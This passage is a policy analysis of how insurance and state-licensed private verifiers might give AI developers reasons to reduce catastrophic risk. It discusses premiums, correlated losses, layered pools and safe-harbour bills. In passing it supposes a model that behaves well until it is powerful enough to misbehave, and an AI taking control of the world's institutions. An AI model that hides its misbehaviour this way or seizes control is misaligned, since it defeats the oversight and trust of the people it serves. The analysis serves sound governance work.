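Suppose *p* is 1% and *K* is $50 million. The premium is $500,000 whether the accident would do $50 million of harm or $1 trillion. A safeguard that halves the chance of the accident saves the developer $250,000 a year. If the harm is $1 trillion, the same safeguard is worth $5 billion a year to everyone else, but the premium gives the developer almost no reason to pay for it.

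Raising the limit would help only up to the amount insurers can pay. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic's share prospectus warns that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If an AI system killed everyone or took control of the world's institutions, nobody could file a claim or pay one, so the insurer's expected cost and the correct premium for that outcome are both zero.

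Insurers struggle to cover AI losses far smaller than human extinction, because many customers depend on the same few models. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and the losses are independent, it pays about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $130 million. If one faulty model causes all the losses at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. It must either hold enough money for the bad year or refuse to sell the policies.

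Insurance can still reduce catastrophic risk when the same safeguard also prevents small accidents. An insurer that covers misdirected payments will want AI agents that stay within their authority, and such agents are less likely to break into other companies. The insurer has much less evidence about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, because that danger doesn't lead to small claims beforehand.

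Nuclear insurance covers very large losses in layers. A July 2026 report by AIUC, with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined a similar arrangement for AI. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would cover tens of billions more, and the government would cover losses beyond that. The pool is the most interesting layer if no law binds AI developers, because they could create it by contract. Developers who had to pay for each other's accidents would have a reason to inspect each other. But the pool would work only if the most careless developer joined, and no insurer or regulator can currently make it join.

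### Private regulators in return for legal protection

Some American states are trying to encourage outside checks by offering AI developers protection from lawsuits. Under a scheme devised by the nonprofit Fathom, the state licenses expert bodies called independent verification organisations. A developer may hire one to check its AI system against safety goals, and if the system passes, the developer gets an advantage in court. Much of this detail comes from a CSIS report that Fathom paid for.

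Connecticut enacted the first version in June 2026. From July 2027 it can license up to five verifiers, and courts will give their findings some weight as evidence. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, goes much further. It would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked for, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar safe harbour.

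This arrangement suits a developer that dislikes regulation, since the developer can decline and lose only the protection. The arrangement still depends on a statute, but the statute changes background law instead of ordering the developer to do anything. The federal draft of June 2026, by contrast, would have required large developers to hire a verifier every six months.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but a verifier known for failing developers would still lose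 business. INPO's inspectors don't have this problem, because a nuclear plant can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

Legal protection also weakens one of the few pressures that developers already face. The threat of lawsuits gives a company and its insurer a reason to look for dangers that no checklist mentions. If a verifier certifies a developer but misses such a danger, a victim in Ohio could find it very hard to win a lawsuit, and the developer would have had less reason to keep looking.
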